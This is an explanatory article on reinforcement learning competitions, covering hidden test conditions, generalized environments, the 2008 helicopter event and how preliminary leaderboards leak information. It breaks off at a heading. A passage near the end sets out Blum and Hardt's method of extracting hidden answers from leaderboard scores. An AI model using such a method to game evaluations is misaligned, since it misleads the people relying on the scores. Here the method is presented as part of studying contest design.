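# Competitions as a research instrument in reinforcement learning: rounds, hidden test conditions and incentives

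## What a reinforcement learning competition is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In a reinforcement learning competition, many teams build learning programs for the same task and submit them to organizers, who rank the programs by how well they act under conditions the teams have not seen. Researchers have run such competitions since the mid-2000s, on problems including Tetris, helicopter control and fleets of warehouse robots.

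The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is what it can perceive of the environment, and a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. It then picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is called the policy, and is now often a neural network. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

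One event in the 2008 competition, for example, was Keepaway. In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues describe a soccer game in which simulated players called keepers try to hold on to the ball in a small area while takers try to win it. The players and ball start in random positions, with the ball near a keeper, and play stops when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the area. Each run from start to stop is called an episode. The starting positions come from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating the same actions with the same seed reproduces the episode. The policy chooses among ready-made skills, such as holding or passing the ball, rather than controlling the players' individual movements. The score is the keepers' average time in possession.

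Most of these tasks are based on a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, and two rules: P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a), the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The quality of a policy π is its expected total reward over an episode of T steps, J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. Organisers cannot observe J directly, so they estimate it by averaging the agent's total reward over episodes run with different seeds. If every moment of possession in Keepaway earns one unit of reward, J is the expected possession time.

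### Why a fixed data set will not do

Most machine learning contests concern prediction. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, follow the statistician David Donoho in describing such a contest in general terms as having a public training data set, competitors with a common task, and a referee who scores each prediction rule on test data that the competitors cannot see. They add that in reinforcement learning, environments take the place of data sets.

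An agent's actions decide what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's guess about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A keeper who never passes, for example, never finds out what happens after a pass. Two agents stop facing the same situations as soon as they act differently, so no recorded list of situations can serve as the test. RLBench, an early benchmark suite by Drew Bagnell and John Langford that its maintainers later put on hold, therefore encoded each problem as a simulator, a program that stands in for the environment. In its least restrictive interface, the user supplies a state, a random seed and an action, and gets back an observation, a reward and a new state. The user can therefore return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time. The most restrictive interface accepts only an action and returns only an observation and a reward,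 which is closer to what the owner of a real robot has to work with.

Entrants usually have the simulator on their own machines, which lets them tailor a method closely to the test, as Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explain in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. When data are scarce, designers can't be sure what process produced them, which limits this tailoring. With a simulator, designers can generate unlimited data and try any number of learning rates and ways of representing the state, until little about the coming test is unknown to them. Unlimited data mostly removes the familiar worry of prediction contests, that a model has memorised its sample. The remaining risk is environment overfitting, in which a learning method is so tailored to one environment that it does worse on others it was meant for. Whiteson and colleagues therefore propose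 testing on a generalized environment, a probability distribution over related environments, as the competitions did with a helicopter that had to hover in unknown wind.

### The parts of a contest

A contest begins when the organisers release a training environment, normally with documentation and a starting kit. The kit often contains a baseline, which is a reference agent for comparison. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) advise organisers to try a simple baseline before announcing anything, because a problem that is trivial or impossibly hard will not separate the entrants. At the end of the contest, the winning score can be compared with the baseline's.

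Entrants then submit their work, in a form that varies by contest. In AAMAS's *Competitions* (2026), the list of contests at a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, one contest requires checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained policies. Another, a maritime game of capture the flag, requires Python code that controls a team of three agents. In other contests, teams submit their training code, and the organisers run it from scratch and score the resulting agent. In every case somebody has to run the agents, which Ustyuzhanin and Carlens note costs more than checking a file of predictions and is harder to budget for. The length of an episode can depend on how good the agent is, so a strong Keepaway team, for example, takes longer to evaluate than a weak one.

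While the contest is open, a leaderboard shows the scores so far. Teams use it heavily. The 2024/5 season of the League of Robot Runners (2026), a contest in coordinating large groups of robots, drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, or about thirty each. Many contests also have preliminary rounds, which may qualify teams for the final, give them feedback, or show the organisers how hard the task is. For example, a contest on computer-generated video games, hosted by the platform AIcrowd, had a warm-up round followed by two numbered rounds.

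The final round decides the ranking. Escalante and colleagues recommend allowing each team a single submission, scoring it on fresh test data, and keeping the results secret until the contest ends. In reinforcement learning, fresh test data can mean new seeds, a changed physical parameter such as wind, or game levels or opponents that no team has seen. Escalante and colleagues also say that most countries legally require a scientific contest to be a game of skill in which chance plays no role. Taken literally, a reinforcement learning contest can hardly meet this requirement, since both the environment and the training usually involve random choices. Organisers can reduce the role of luck by averaging over more episodes, but this takes more computing time.

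### Contests, benchmarks and experiments

A benchmark and a contest can use the same simulator, but they differ in who runs the test and when. A benchmark stays open indefinitely, and researchers run their own methods on it and publish their own scores. A contest has a deadline and a referee, so it can keep its test secret. Whiteson and colleagues think secrecy is feasible when a neutral party tests everyone at about the same time, but probably infeasible for comparisons that stretch over years.

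John Langford's post *Benchmarks for RL* ranks well-run prediction competitions as the most trustworthy evidence, followed by benchmarks and then simulated data. A competition can still mislead if it has too many entries, too little test data or an unlucky choice of problem, but Langford thought these dangers were better controlled in competitions than anywhere else. Reinforcement learning competitions are hard to place in this ranking because most of them use simulated data. Langford thought there was typically little reason to believe that simulated data share the structure of real problems.

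Volz and Naujoks (2020) take the opposite view from Langford in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*. A competition has to name a winner, so its organisers must choose a winning criterion, and any criterion favours some approaches over others. They define a benchmark as a set of test cases that probe different abilities, with no need for a final ranking. They add that a contest fixes one setting, so results under a given time limit per move may not show how the same agents would perform with more time. They disagree with Langford less than it seems, because they were considering a separate question on which a contest can do well or badly regardless of how it does on his. Langford was asking whether a score was obtained honestly, and they were asking how well it generalises beyond the setting that produced it.

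A controlled experiment differs from both because the experimenter assigns the methods. To compare two learning algorithms, the experimenter gives each the same network, tuning effort and number of runs, so that a difference in score has one likely cause. In a contest the teams choose their own methods, and their scores also depend on their skill, spare time and hardware. Writing about research on algorithms in general, Hooker (1995) complained in *Testing Heuristics* that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, and that it diverts effort from experiments to polishing code. Frank Hutter, a machine learning researcher quoted by Escalante and colleagues, has competed in several challenges and organised some. He reports that among several skilled teams, the one with the most manpower and engineering drive often wins, and that it is often unclear why one entry beats another.

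Hutter's remedy is to split the contest into separate competitions, such as one for tuning a given system and another for designing its neural network, with everything else held fixed. Organisers could then use the winning component from one competition in the next. This would be close to a controlled experiment with volunteers, but entrants would lose the freedom to combine ideas, which is what attracts many of them.

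Experiments have their own difficulties. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) report in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly test agents with millions of parameters on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience. Experiments on that scale often conflict with the need for statistical evidence. So the alternative to a contest result is often a published experiment with few runs, tuned by the people who invented the method.

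### From a workshop to an annual event

The reinforcement learning community's contests grew out of a workshop in 2004. An event in 2005 compared agents on shared problems but did not separate training from testing, so entrants could tune their agents on the problems that decided the result. The organisers separated the two in 2006, for what they called the First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition. It included a pentathlon, which went to the agent that performed best across five domains. White's *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* cites the KDD Cup in data mining and RoboCup in robotics as examples of regular contests that had pushed a field forward.

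The next contest opened in November 2007 and ended at a machine learning conference in Helsinki in July 2008. Its announcement, *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2007), describes a mix of familiar benchmark problems and harder ones "of real-world complexity". ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition Workshop 2008 Program* (2008) lists six events: Mountain Car (a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley), Tetris, helicopter control, Keepaway, a real-time strategy game and a "polyathlon". It also lists a 45-minute post-mortem.

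*Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes how the organisers had fundamentally redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. The contest now had three phases. In the training phase, entrants practised freely on problems the organisers had released. In the proving phase, they tried their agents on problems outside the training set and saw the results. The testing phase, on further unseen problems, determined the ranking. Most later contests keep some version of this arrangement, with the proving phase as a preliminary round and the testing phase as the final.

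According to the printed version of the same article, *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions* (2010), the organisers kept the evaluation framework in 2009 but changed the events. The competition's aim was still broad in 2014, when Dimitrakakis, Li and Tziortziotis described it in *The reinforcement learning competition* as "very general learning agents for arbitrary reinforcement learning problems", together with an unbiased test of algorithms.

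### Hosted platforms and the contests of 2025 and 2026

The setting changed around 2017, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, started a dedicated competition track, which reached its tenth edition in 2026. Two platforms date from the same year, AIcrowd, which began as a research project at the Swiss university EPFL, and EvalAI, which is open source. So does Learning to Run, a contest to make a simulated human body run. A platform can handle registration, scoring and the leaderboard, so a research group with a good environment no longer has to build these itself. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens count 210 AI competitions in 2022, 158 of them on the major platforms. A typical contest that year drew about 30 entries on AIcrowd and 1,200 on Kaggle, the largest platform. Platforms can also close, as CodaLab did in 2025 after 13 years, according to its successor, Codabench.

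Recent contests are more specialised than the old polyathlon, and many no longer require reinforcement learning. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 18 contests, including three in a group called "Multiagent Systems and Reinforcement Learning". Two of those were largely about language models: the MindGames Challenge, on games of deception and coordination, and the PokéAgent Challenge, on Pokémon. In their description for NeurIPS (2025), the PokéAgent organisers offered entrants more than 3.5 million recorded battles and baselines that included hand-written rules, reinforcement learning and language models. MyoChallenge, in its fourth edition, stayed closer to the older tradition, with a simulated body of muscles and tendons that had to score against a moving goalkeeper. The NeurIPS (2026) list has 16 contests and no group with reinforcement learning in its name; the closest is "Robotics, Agents, and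 Embodied AI".

Other competitions in 2026 vary more. Besides capture the flag, AAMAS has a contest in environments that change while the agent is acting, and one in which agents or tasks can join and leave at any time. The League of Robot Runners has added random delays, so robots may fail to move on time. In August the GLEE Competition (2026) had language-based agents bargain and negotiate live with other agents and with people. The contest on changing environments and the League both accept any solution method, and in the League planning and mathematical programming compete with learning. A planner's win in such a contest is a result about the task, and it bears on reinforcement learning only if some team made a serious attempt to use reinforcement learning.

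A contest result is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Suppose one Keepaway entry averages 14 seconds of possession in the final and another averages 12. This shows that the first program did better in those particular episodes. Concluding that it is the better Keepaway player requires enough episodes to rule out luck. Concluding that its learning method is better also requires some assurance that the winners did not simply have more computers or know more about the test. A Keepaway final provides almost no evidence about whether the method would do well at anything else.

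Researchers disagree about how much of this contests can deliver. One position paper is titled *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) credits contests with advances, but finds that in most of them the entries are usually specific to one domain, built to use as much computing power as possible, and not guaranteed to be reproducible. If that is right, many contests have identified the best agent but not the best method. In its guidelines for reviewers of contest proposals, NeurIPS (2026) asks for "scientific insight and lasting community resources, not just a leaderboard". Whether a contest can provide that insight depends a great deal on what the organisers hold back from entrants until the final.

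## Why the test conditions are hidden

The best policy for Mountain Car is well known. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) imagine a "learning algorithm" that uses this policy from the first episode and never changes it. Nothing can beat it on the standard version of the task, but it learns nothing and would fail at almost any other task. If a competition announced its exact version of Mountain Car in advance, this program would win first prize.

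For the 2008 competition, some of its organisers devised a remedy, which was to keep entrants uncertain about which version of the task they would face. In 2011 Whiteson and colleagues developed this idea into a general account of how tests of learning methods mislead.

### The argument

In their account, a designer builds an agent and an evaluator scores it over a series of independent trials. They assume that the designer is self-interested, meaning that the designer wants the highest score even if the agent will do badly elsewhere. They think bias is typically unintentional and don't mean that researchers cheat. But if even a self-interested designer can't exploit a test, honest designers no longer have to worry about their own biases, because building a good agent and getting a good score become nearly the same task.

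Most scores matter only as evidence that a method works in a wider range of conditions, which Whiteson and colleagues call the target distribution. Researchers publish Mountain Car scores for this reason, since nobody needs a Mountain Car controller. Evaluation overfitting happens when an agent does well in the test but not across the target distribution. In data overfitting, the agent's learned policy suits one sample of data and does worse on fresh data from the same environment. In environment overfitting, the learning method itself fails to carry over to other environments.

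Overfitting to known test conditions does more damage in reinforcement learning than in prediction, as Whiteson and colleagues explain in their 2009 paper. Retuning an overfit classifier for a new problem takes computing time. Many reinforcement learning agents have to earn reward while they learn, so retuning them also means losing reward while trying bad settings on the actual task. An agent tailored to the test conditions can also skip exploration, the skill it would most need in an unfamiliar environment.

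Specialising is often sensible, however. An engineer who needs a helicopter controller has no reason to care how it plays Tetris. Whiteson and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing fitting from overfitting. Fitting means tailoring a method to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, which they consider always desirable. Overfitting, which they consider always undesirable, means tailoring the method to the test at the expense of the target distribution. The engineer is fitting to a narrow target. Someone must still decide how wide the target should be, and the definitions don't help with that. Whiteson and colleagues do point out that a target of one environment would leave nothing to learn, because a designer who knows its rules can compute a good policy by planning. Chance events may remain, but no amount of data makes them more predictable.

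Later research weakened part of Whiteson and colleagues' argument, which relied on unlimited simulator data to prevent data overfitting. Large neural networks trained on limited sets of game levels became specialised to those levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents playing a platform game called CoinRun needed far more training levels to do well on new ones than earlier studies had given them. Hidden levels therefore now guard against policies that memorise their training levels, as well as over-tailored methods.

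### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

The remedy is the generalized environment, written G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩. Θ is a set of environments, each of them a complete Markov decision process θ, and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. If S(x, θ) is the score of agent x in a trial on θ, the quantity of interest is the average over draws:

J_G(x) = E[S(x, θ)], with θ drawn from μ.

In the helicopter event, θ represented the wind. The agent doesn't have the value of θ when a trial starts, and no amount of tuning beforehand can supply it.

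Whiteson and colleagues describe three ways to run such a test. In the open method, everyone knows G. Designers can draw any number of practice environments from it, and the evaluator draws new ones for the final. Tailoring an agent to a single θ no longer helps, so the method protects against environment overfitting. Designers can still tailor an agent to G as a whole, which is harmless if G is the real target, but often G only approximates it. For example, the people who build a helicopter simulator may have limited information about typical winds. If designers know that the simulated wind never exceeds a certain speed, they can build agents that rely on this limit and crash in stronger real winds. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting.

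The secret method guards against it. Designers receive a fixed handful of practice environments and no other information about G, and the evaluator tests on different draws from G. To be safe, designers need an agent that does well under any distribution that could plausibly have produced the practice set. The organisers also don't have to write G down, because they only need to produce examples from it, just as people can collect photographs for an image contest without defining the distribution of all photographs.

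Hiding the test conditions requires a trusted third party to keep them secret, which is why the method suits one-off contests. In 2008 the organisers hid, among other things, how often each piece came up in Tetris. They told entrants in a message, archived as *BibTeX entry*, that they "felt it was necessary to keep the integrity of the competition".

After the contest ended, Tanner (2008) announced in *First Dump of the Secret Code* that the public could download the scripts that had generated the test cases, along with all the parameter values. The Tetris test had used ten cases that were separate from the ten in the proving phase, so entrants could not have learned about the specific test cases from their practice scores. One entrant was soon using the code to try to reproduce the Tetris results. Publishing the code let others check the final, but it also meant that the next contest would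 need new hidden test conditions.

The meta-generalized method is meant to give the same protection without secrecy. It uses a distribution over generalized environments, H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩. The evaluator draws one generalized environment from Γ according to τ, runs the agent on a series of environments from it, and then draws another. One series of helicopter flights might come from a calm region and the next from a gusty one. The agent can learn during a series what its region is like, so the two layers aren't equivalent to a single large distribution. Designers may know H and practise on it freely. But the evaluator needs many more trials, possibly a prohibitive number. Designers can also still tailor their agents to H, so the original problem recurs at the level of H if the organisers have misjudged the range of regions.

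Any researcher could use the open method without a referee, but many have not. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends it for research on teams of learning agents, where researchers commonly tested agents on the same map they had trained them on.

### What a varied test can detect

Whiteson and colleagues also ran an experiment on tile coding, a method that divides the range of each state variable, such as the car's position, into cells and learns a value for each combination of cells. A simple version needs the designer to set the range beforehand, and if the range is too wide, the cells are too coarse. They wrote an adaptive version that stretches its cells to cover the range seen so far and carries its learned values over to the new grid.

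They then built many variants of three standard tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Puddle World (crossing a field while avoiding puddles). Each variant had its own amount of random disturbance and either a fixed or a random starting point. Each also distorted the observations in its own way, for example by rescaling or inverting them, so the ranges of observed values differed enormously between variants.

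Three families of agents took part. The adaptive agents had no information about the ranges, the baseline agents used one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and the "cheater" agents received the exact range of each variant in advance. Each family had 3,024 configurations, covering every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of a parameter that controls how far back credit for a reward reaches, four numbers of tilings, four numbers of cells and three layouts. Each configuration ran on 25 tuning environments for 70,000 steps per trial. The one with the highest average reward per episode in each family then had one trial in each of 100 new environments. This procedure was repeated for each of the three tasks.

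The baseline agents did badly. The adaptive agents beat them by a statistically significant margin in all three tasks and roughly matched the cheaters, which had been given the right range. The paper argues that this advantage would disappear on a single environment, because any designer could find the right range by trial and error and type it in. It reports no single-environment comparison to confirm this, though the reasoning is hard to fault. The paper also acknowledges that the variants were designed to favour the adaptive agents, so the experiment can't show that varied tests rank methods better in general. It does show that a varied test can reveal a useful ability that designers could make redundant on a single environment by setting the range themselves.

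### Scores on different scales

When a test covers several environments, a plain average of the scores can mislead because rewards have no natural unit. Mountain Car subtracts one point per step, but its inventor could have chosen a thousand without changing the best policy.

Suppose agent X scores −100 in Mountain Car and −60 in Acrobot, while agent Y scores −120 and −50. X has the better average, −80 against −85. Multiplying all Acrobot rewards by ten changes the averages to −350 for X and −310 for Y, so Y wins even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

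The alternative is to compare agents in pairs, which needs no common scale for scores. Whiteson and colleagues compare agents X and Y by the probability that X outscores Y in a random trial on the same environment, P(S_X > S_Y). The sign test, a standard statistical test, uses the number of trials X won to check whether X's advantage could be luck. To choose among many agents, they treat each trial as a voter and use Copeland's method, an election rule that picks the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests.

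The choice of summary made little difference within each of the three tasks, but it mattered when the tasks were pooled into one test. In the pooled test, the adaptive agent with the highest average did significantly worse in head-to-head trials than the agent ranked first by Copeland's method. Copeland's method is designed to favour agents that win head-to-head, so this comparison can't settle which agent is better, but it shows that the choice of summary can change the winner.

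Pairwise comparison also has a weakness, because it ignores the size of each win or loss. A helicopter agent that hovers slightly better than its rival in nine winds out of ten and crashes in the tenth wins the comparison, even though the crash matters more than the small improvements. The paper therefore recommends average reward when the environments are similar and the variation reflects real uncertainty, as with wind, and pairwise comparison when the environments differ in kind.

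### What organisers can hide

Wind is one of several things that organisers can keep from entrants, and each tests something different.

| Hidden condition | Example | What the final then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting positions in Keepaway | Whether the agent reacts to what it observes or replays a memorised sequence |
| Physical parameter | Wind speed, friction, the weight of a part | Whether the agent can cope with, or adjust to, a world that responds differently |
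| Appearance | Colours, camera angle | Whether the policy depends on visual details that don't matter |
| Level | The layout of a platform game | Whether a skill carries over to new layouts under the same rules |
| Whole task | A game with unfamiliar rules | Whether the learning method carries over when the skill can't |
| Opponent | Another team's capture-the-flag agents | Whether a strategy survives play that it was not built for |

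*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts most of these into one framework. Each version of an environment has a context, such as a seed, a level number or a list of parameters, that stays fixed during an episode. The context can affect where the agent starts, how the world responds, what the agent sees and what earns reward. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, and the difference between its average reward on the two sets is its generalisation gap. A small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well, since an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

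The same hidden condition can also test different things depending on whether the agent may learn during the final. Kirk and colleagues study the zero-shot case, in which all training stops before the test. In the 2008 competition, by contrast, the agent could keep learning throughout each test run and every reward along the way counted, so an unseen wind tested how quickly and safely the agent could adjust. In a contest that scores finished policies, the same wind tests whether one policy can handle every wind, perhaps by using its memory of the past few seconds.

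It also matters how much the hidden cases differ from the practice cases. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, the standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range of levels the same generator can produce. The difference is larger for a robot that trains in simulation and then has to work in a real room, because no single generator produced both. Kirk and colleagues also caution against relying on generated levels alone, because changing the seed changes many things at once and a researcher can't tell from a bad score what the agent failed to handle. They recommend combining generated levels with factors that the experimenter can vary one at a time, which would be good advice for any contest organizer who wants to explain the ranking.

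Hiding a whole task is the most demanding option. *Results of IPC 2008* (Fern, Tadepalli and Khardon, 2008) describes how an international planning competition did this in its 2008 learning track. The problem domains only had to stay secret until the teams froze their code. The organisers then released the domains with some training problems, and the frozen systems had two weeks to learn from them.

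A current example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. Entrants in a preview contest developed their agents on three public games and were ranked on three private ones, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The full version has 25 public games, 55 for testing models over the internet and another 55 for the official competition. The ARC Prize Foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

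The public games have already lost much of their value as a test. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that all 25 can be won by unintelligent means, such as repeating a single action. By July 2026, the coding agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) had nearly perfect scores on them. The paper interprets this as saturation of the public set only.

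The foundation's own trials suggest that success on some games can carry over unevenly to others. It hired researchers to write harnesses, programs that guide a language model through a task, using three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, the model Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the results suggest that the harness carried over to some new games and not to others. The foundation instead concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. In a final with only a few hidden games, the harness could have scored very high or near zero, depending on which games were chosen.

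### The 2008 helicopter event

The 2008 helicopter event was a nearly pure case of the secret method. Each episode simulated ten minutes of flight. Ten times a second, the agent received nine numbers describing the helicopter's motion and position, and set four controls. Its reward at each step was minus the sum of the squares of those nine numbers, so perfect hovering scored zero. A crash ended the episode and gave the agent the worst possible reward for every remaining step.

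The hidden condition was a steady horizontal wind, with its component along each axis drawn uniformly between −5 and 5 metres per second. Entrants didn't know this. They received ten training cases, each with its own wind, and a baseline policy that never crashed but hovered poorly. The final consisted of 15 test runs of 1,000 episodes each, with a new wind for every run.

The winning team used neuroevolution, which improves a neural network by repeatedly making random changes to it and keeping the versions that score best. Evolving a good policy took tens of thousands of practice episodes, many of them ending in crashes, so the team couldn't do it during a test run. Instead, it evolved one policy in advance for each of the ten training winds. In each test run, its agent tried each policy for one episode, then used the best-scoring one for the remaining 990.

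Six entries completed the test, and every rival accrued at least 100 times as much negative reward as the winner. Crashes explain part of the gap. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid, which evolved its policies during the test, kept pace for about a third of the final, then crashed three times and finished fourth. One rival never crashed but still accrued about 100 times the winner's negative reward. Because the reward squares every deviation, a hundredfold difference corresponds to straying roughly ten times as far from a perfect hover.

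The winning team developed a better method after the contest. During the contest it had tried to learn a model of the helicopter from flight data, so that it could evolve policies without risking a crash, but its models were too inaccurate. It later got this approach working with equations that other researchers had developed for real helicopters. A model learned from a single flight still did worse than the contest entry, but an incremental version did significantly better. This version updated the model and evolved a new policy after each flight, until the real flights went as well as the model predicted. The team could compare the methods on 100 test cases because the organisers released them after the contest. The final had therefore ranked what the teams could get working by the deadline.

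The event measured little of the winner's learning, nearly all of which had taken place beforehand on the team's own computers. Some adaptation was still necessary during the runs. When the team flew its best networks, each evolved for one wind, in all ten training winds, none crashed, but their penalties were about ten times as large as in their own wind. A single fixed policy would have lost to an agent that adjusted. But the winner adjusted only by choosing from a list of ten, and it finished doing so after 1% of each run.

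This worked because the hidden distribution was so narrow. The possible winds fill a square ten metres per second on a side. If ten training winds are drawn at random from it, a new wind will on average be roughly two metres per second from the nearest one. The organisers had kept the range secret, but ten examples were enough to cover it. In the terms of the 2011 paper, the winner had fitted G without overfitting it, and it fully deserved to win. The result is good evidence that its agent could hover in steady, moderate wind, but much weaker evidence that the agent was good at learning to fly in conditions nobody had prepared it for.

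The winners later judged that the event had not varied the task enough, so they built a harder version with no wind, in which 12 parameters of the helicopter's dynamics changed from run to run. Covering 12 parameters as densely as ten cases cover two would take about a million cases, so preparing a list in advance is impractical. Trying out ready-made policies also became too dangerous, because no policy was safe on every helicopter.

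Entrants with enough computing power can train across a very large range of possible test conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which consisted of puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. If the private puzzles come from the same distribution, the model will have practised on something close to each of them without seeing any. As evidence, the foundation cites a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

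In 2009 Whiteson and colleagues proposed a simple response when scores approach the ceiling: enlarge Θ. The organisers of the 2009 event did something similar by making the wind change during flight. It is harder to choose how much variation to add. When the winners of 2008 built their 12-parameter version, they needed enough variation to make it more difficult than the contest, but not so much that no policy could stay in the air long enough to collect the data a learner needs. They found a workable setting only after extensive trials with their own agents.

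## Preliminary rounds, leaderboards and what they leak

Entrants need feedback before the final, but every published score reveals a little about the test cases behind it. Most contests therefore have two sets of hidden cases. Organisers score the preliminary round on one set, which teams gradually learn about as they submit, and leave the other unused until the final.

### What a preliminary round is for

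A preliminary round saves money by cutting the field before the expensive tests begin. Learning to Run, the 2017 contest with a simulated human body, drew 442 teams. Only teams that scored at least 15 points could enter the play-off, where the organisers ran each agent ten times instead of three (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, *Learning to Run challenge*, 2018). The saving was larger in Driving SMARTS, a simulated self-driving contest, because its second stage involved training as well as testing. Under its rules, the organisers would train the agents of at most six teams, chosen by their rank in the first stage (*NeurIPS 2022 Competition*, 2022).

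A preliminary round also shows whether the software works. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of a contest for language-model agents. Of 300 submission attempts, 53 failed the platform's checks on packaging and format. In a final that allows one submission per team, such an error would leave the team with no valid entry. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the organisers of a contest on running electricity grids used a warm-up phase to improve their software and adjust the difficulty. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) is the plan for a contest on predicting how well neural networks generalise. The organisers would first run each final entry on the old data, and go on to the private data only if it finished in time.

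Learning by Doing, a 2021 contest with a track on simulated robot arms, separated debugging from scoring. Entrants could submit up to 15 controllers a day for debugging on CodaLab (2021), the platform that hosted the contest, and see all of the controllers' output. These controllers received fake observations, and their commands never reached a simulated arm, so entrants could fix their code without learning anything about the test.

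Feedback on performance is harder to give safely, because the details that help a team find its mistakes also reveal more of the test. On the forum of *The Algonauts Project 2023*, a contest on predicting brain activity, a participant called huze warned that separate scores for each brain region could lead to overfitting. The organisers replied that they had chosen to provide these scores "knowing it may contribute to potential leakage", because they thought participants and the contest were better off with them.

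### Getting from the leaderboard to the final

The robot track of the Learning by Doing competition had unusually careful rules. For each of 24 simulated arms, a controller had to make the arm's tip follow ten target paths. The leaderboard used 12 of the arms, and the final ranking used the other 12 (Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022). Teams had movement recordings from all 24, so the final arms weren't new to them, but no published score had involved those arms.

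During the main phase, a team could submit up to three controllers a day and 200 in total. It then had two weeks and up to 60 further submissions to choose its final entry. In those two weeks, CodaLab ran every controller on all 24 arms to catch programming errors, but showed only the score on the first 12. The final used each team's last complete submission, and the organisers kept the results hidden until publication.

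The last-submission rule leaves the choice to the team, which may prefer the agent that did best in its own tests. The CODS organisers instead took each team's submission with the highest public score, which is simpler but tends to pick submissions that were lucky on the public cases. In each track, the public tasks also counted for 60% of a team's final result and the hidden tasks for 30%, so luck on the public tasks counted twice as much as luck on the hidden ones. The other 10% was for a measure of semantic similarity, which had almost no effect because of a scaling error.

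A qualifying threshold such as the one in Learning to Run does less damage, because preliminary scores don't carry over to the play-off. A team that qualifies by luck will probably lose there. The threshold can still exclude a good team that was unlucky, so a sensible organiser sets it well below the scores of the likely winners.

The first stage of Driving SMARTS, which had its own prizes, used the same withheld cases for its leaderboard and for choosing the winners. The main protection against overfitting was a limit of six submissions.

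### How repeated submissions inflate a score

Suppose a team submits k equally good agents. The test covers only a few episodes, so each score equals the agents' true quality J plus an error with standard deviation σ. The leaderboard shows the team's best score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score exceeds J by about 0.85σ on average for k = 3, 1.16σ for k = 5 and 1.97σ for k = 25.

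Suppose that possession times in Keepaway have a standard deviation of six seconds across episodes. An average over nine episodes then has a standard deviation of 6/√9 = 2 seconds. A team that submits 25 equally good agents can expect its best score to be almost four seconds above their true average. This would hide a real disadvantage of two or three seconds against a team that submitted once.

The calculation overstates the problem when every submission faces the same starting positions, because an easy set raises all the scores together. Only error that differs between submissions inflates the best score relative to the rest.

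Organisers make the same kind of selection when they name a winner. The top score among 25 equally good finalists is also about 1.97σ too high, compared with 1.16σ among five. Isabelle Guyon, one of the organisers of Learning by Doing, calls this organiser overfitting in her slides on contest design. She considers letting only the top k teams from the development phase compete in the final and checking the winner on data collected after the contest. She leaves the best value of k open. A small k reduces the inflation but makes it more likely that a noisy preliminary round eliminates the best team.

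A team can also deliberately use the scores to work out the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) show how in *The Ladder* with an attack on prediction contests. Suppose each of n hidden answers is 0 or 1. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and keeps those whose scores show that more than half the guesses are right. The attacker then takes a majority vote among the remaining lists for each answer. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

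The final list's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), even though the attacker knows nothing about the problem. When a team prepares all k submissions in advance and picks the best, the inflation grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). For 100 submissions, √k is 10 and √(log k) is about 2. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score improved steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

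If a reinforcement learning leaderboard always used the same seeds, an entrant could train against it. Neuroevolution, the method that won the 2008 helicopter event, would then gradually fit a network to those seeds.

### Mapping a remote environment

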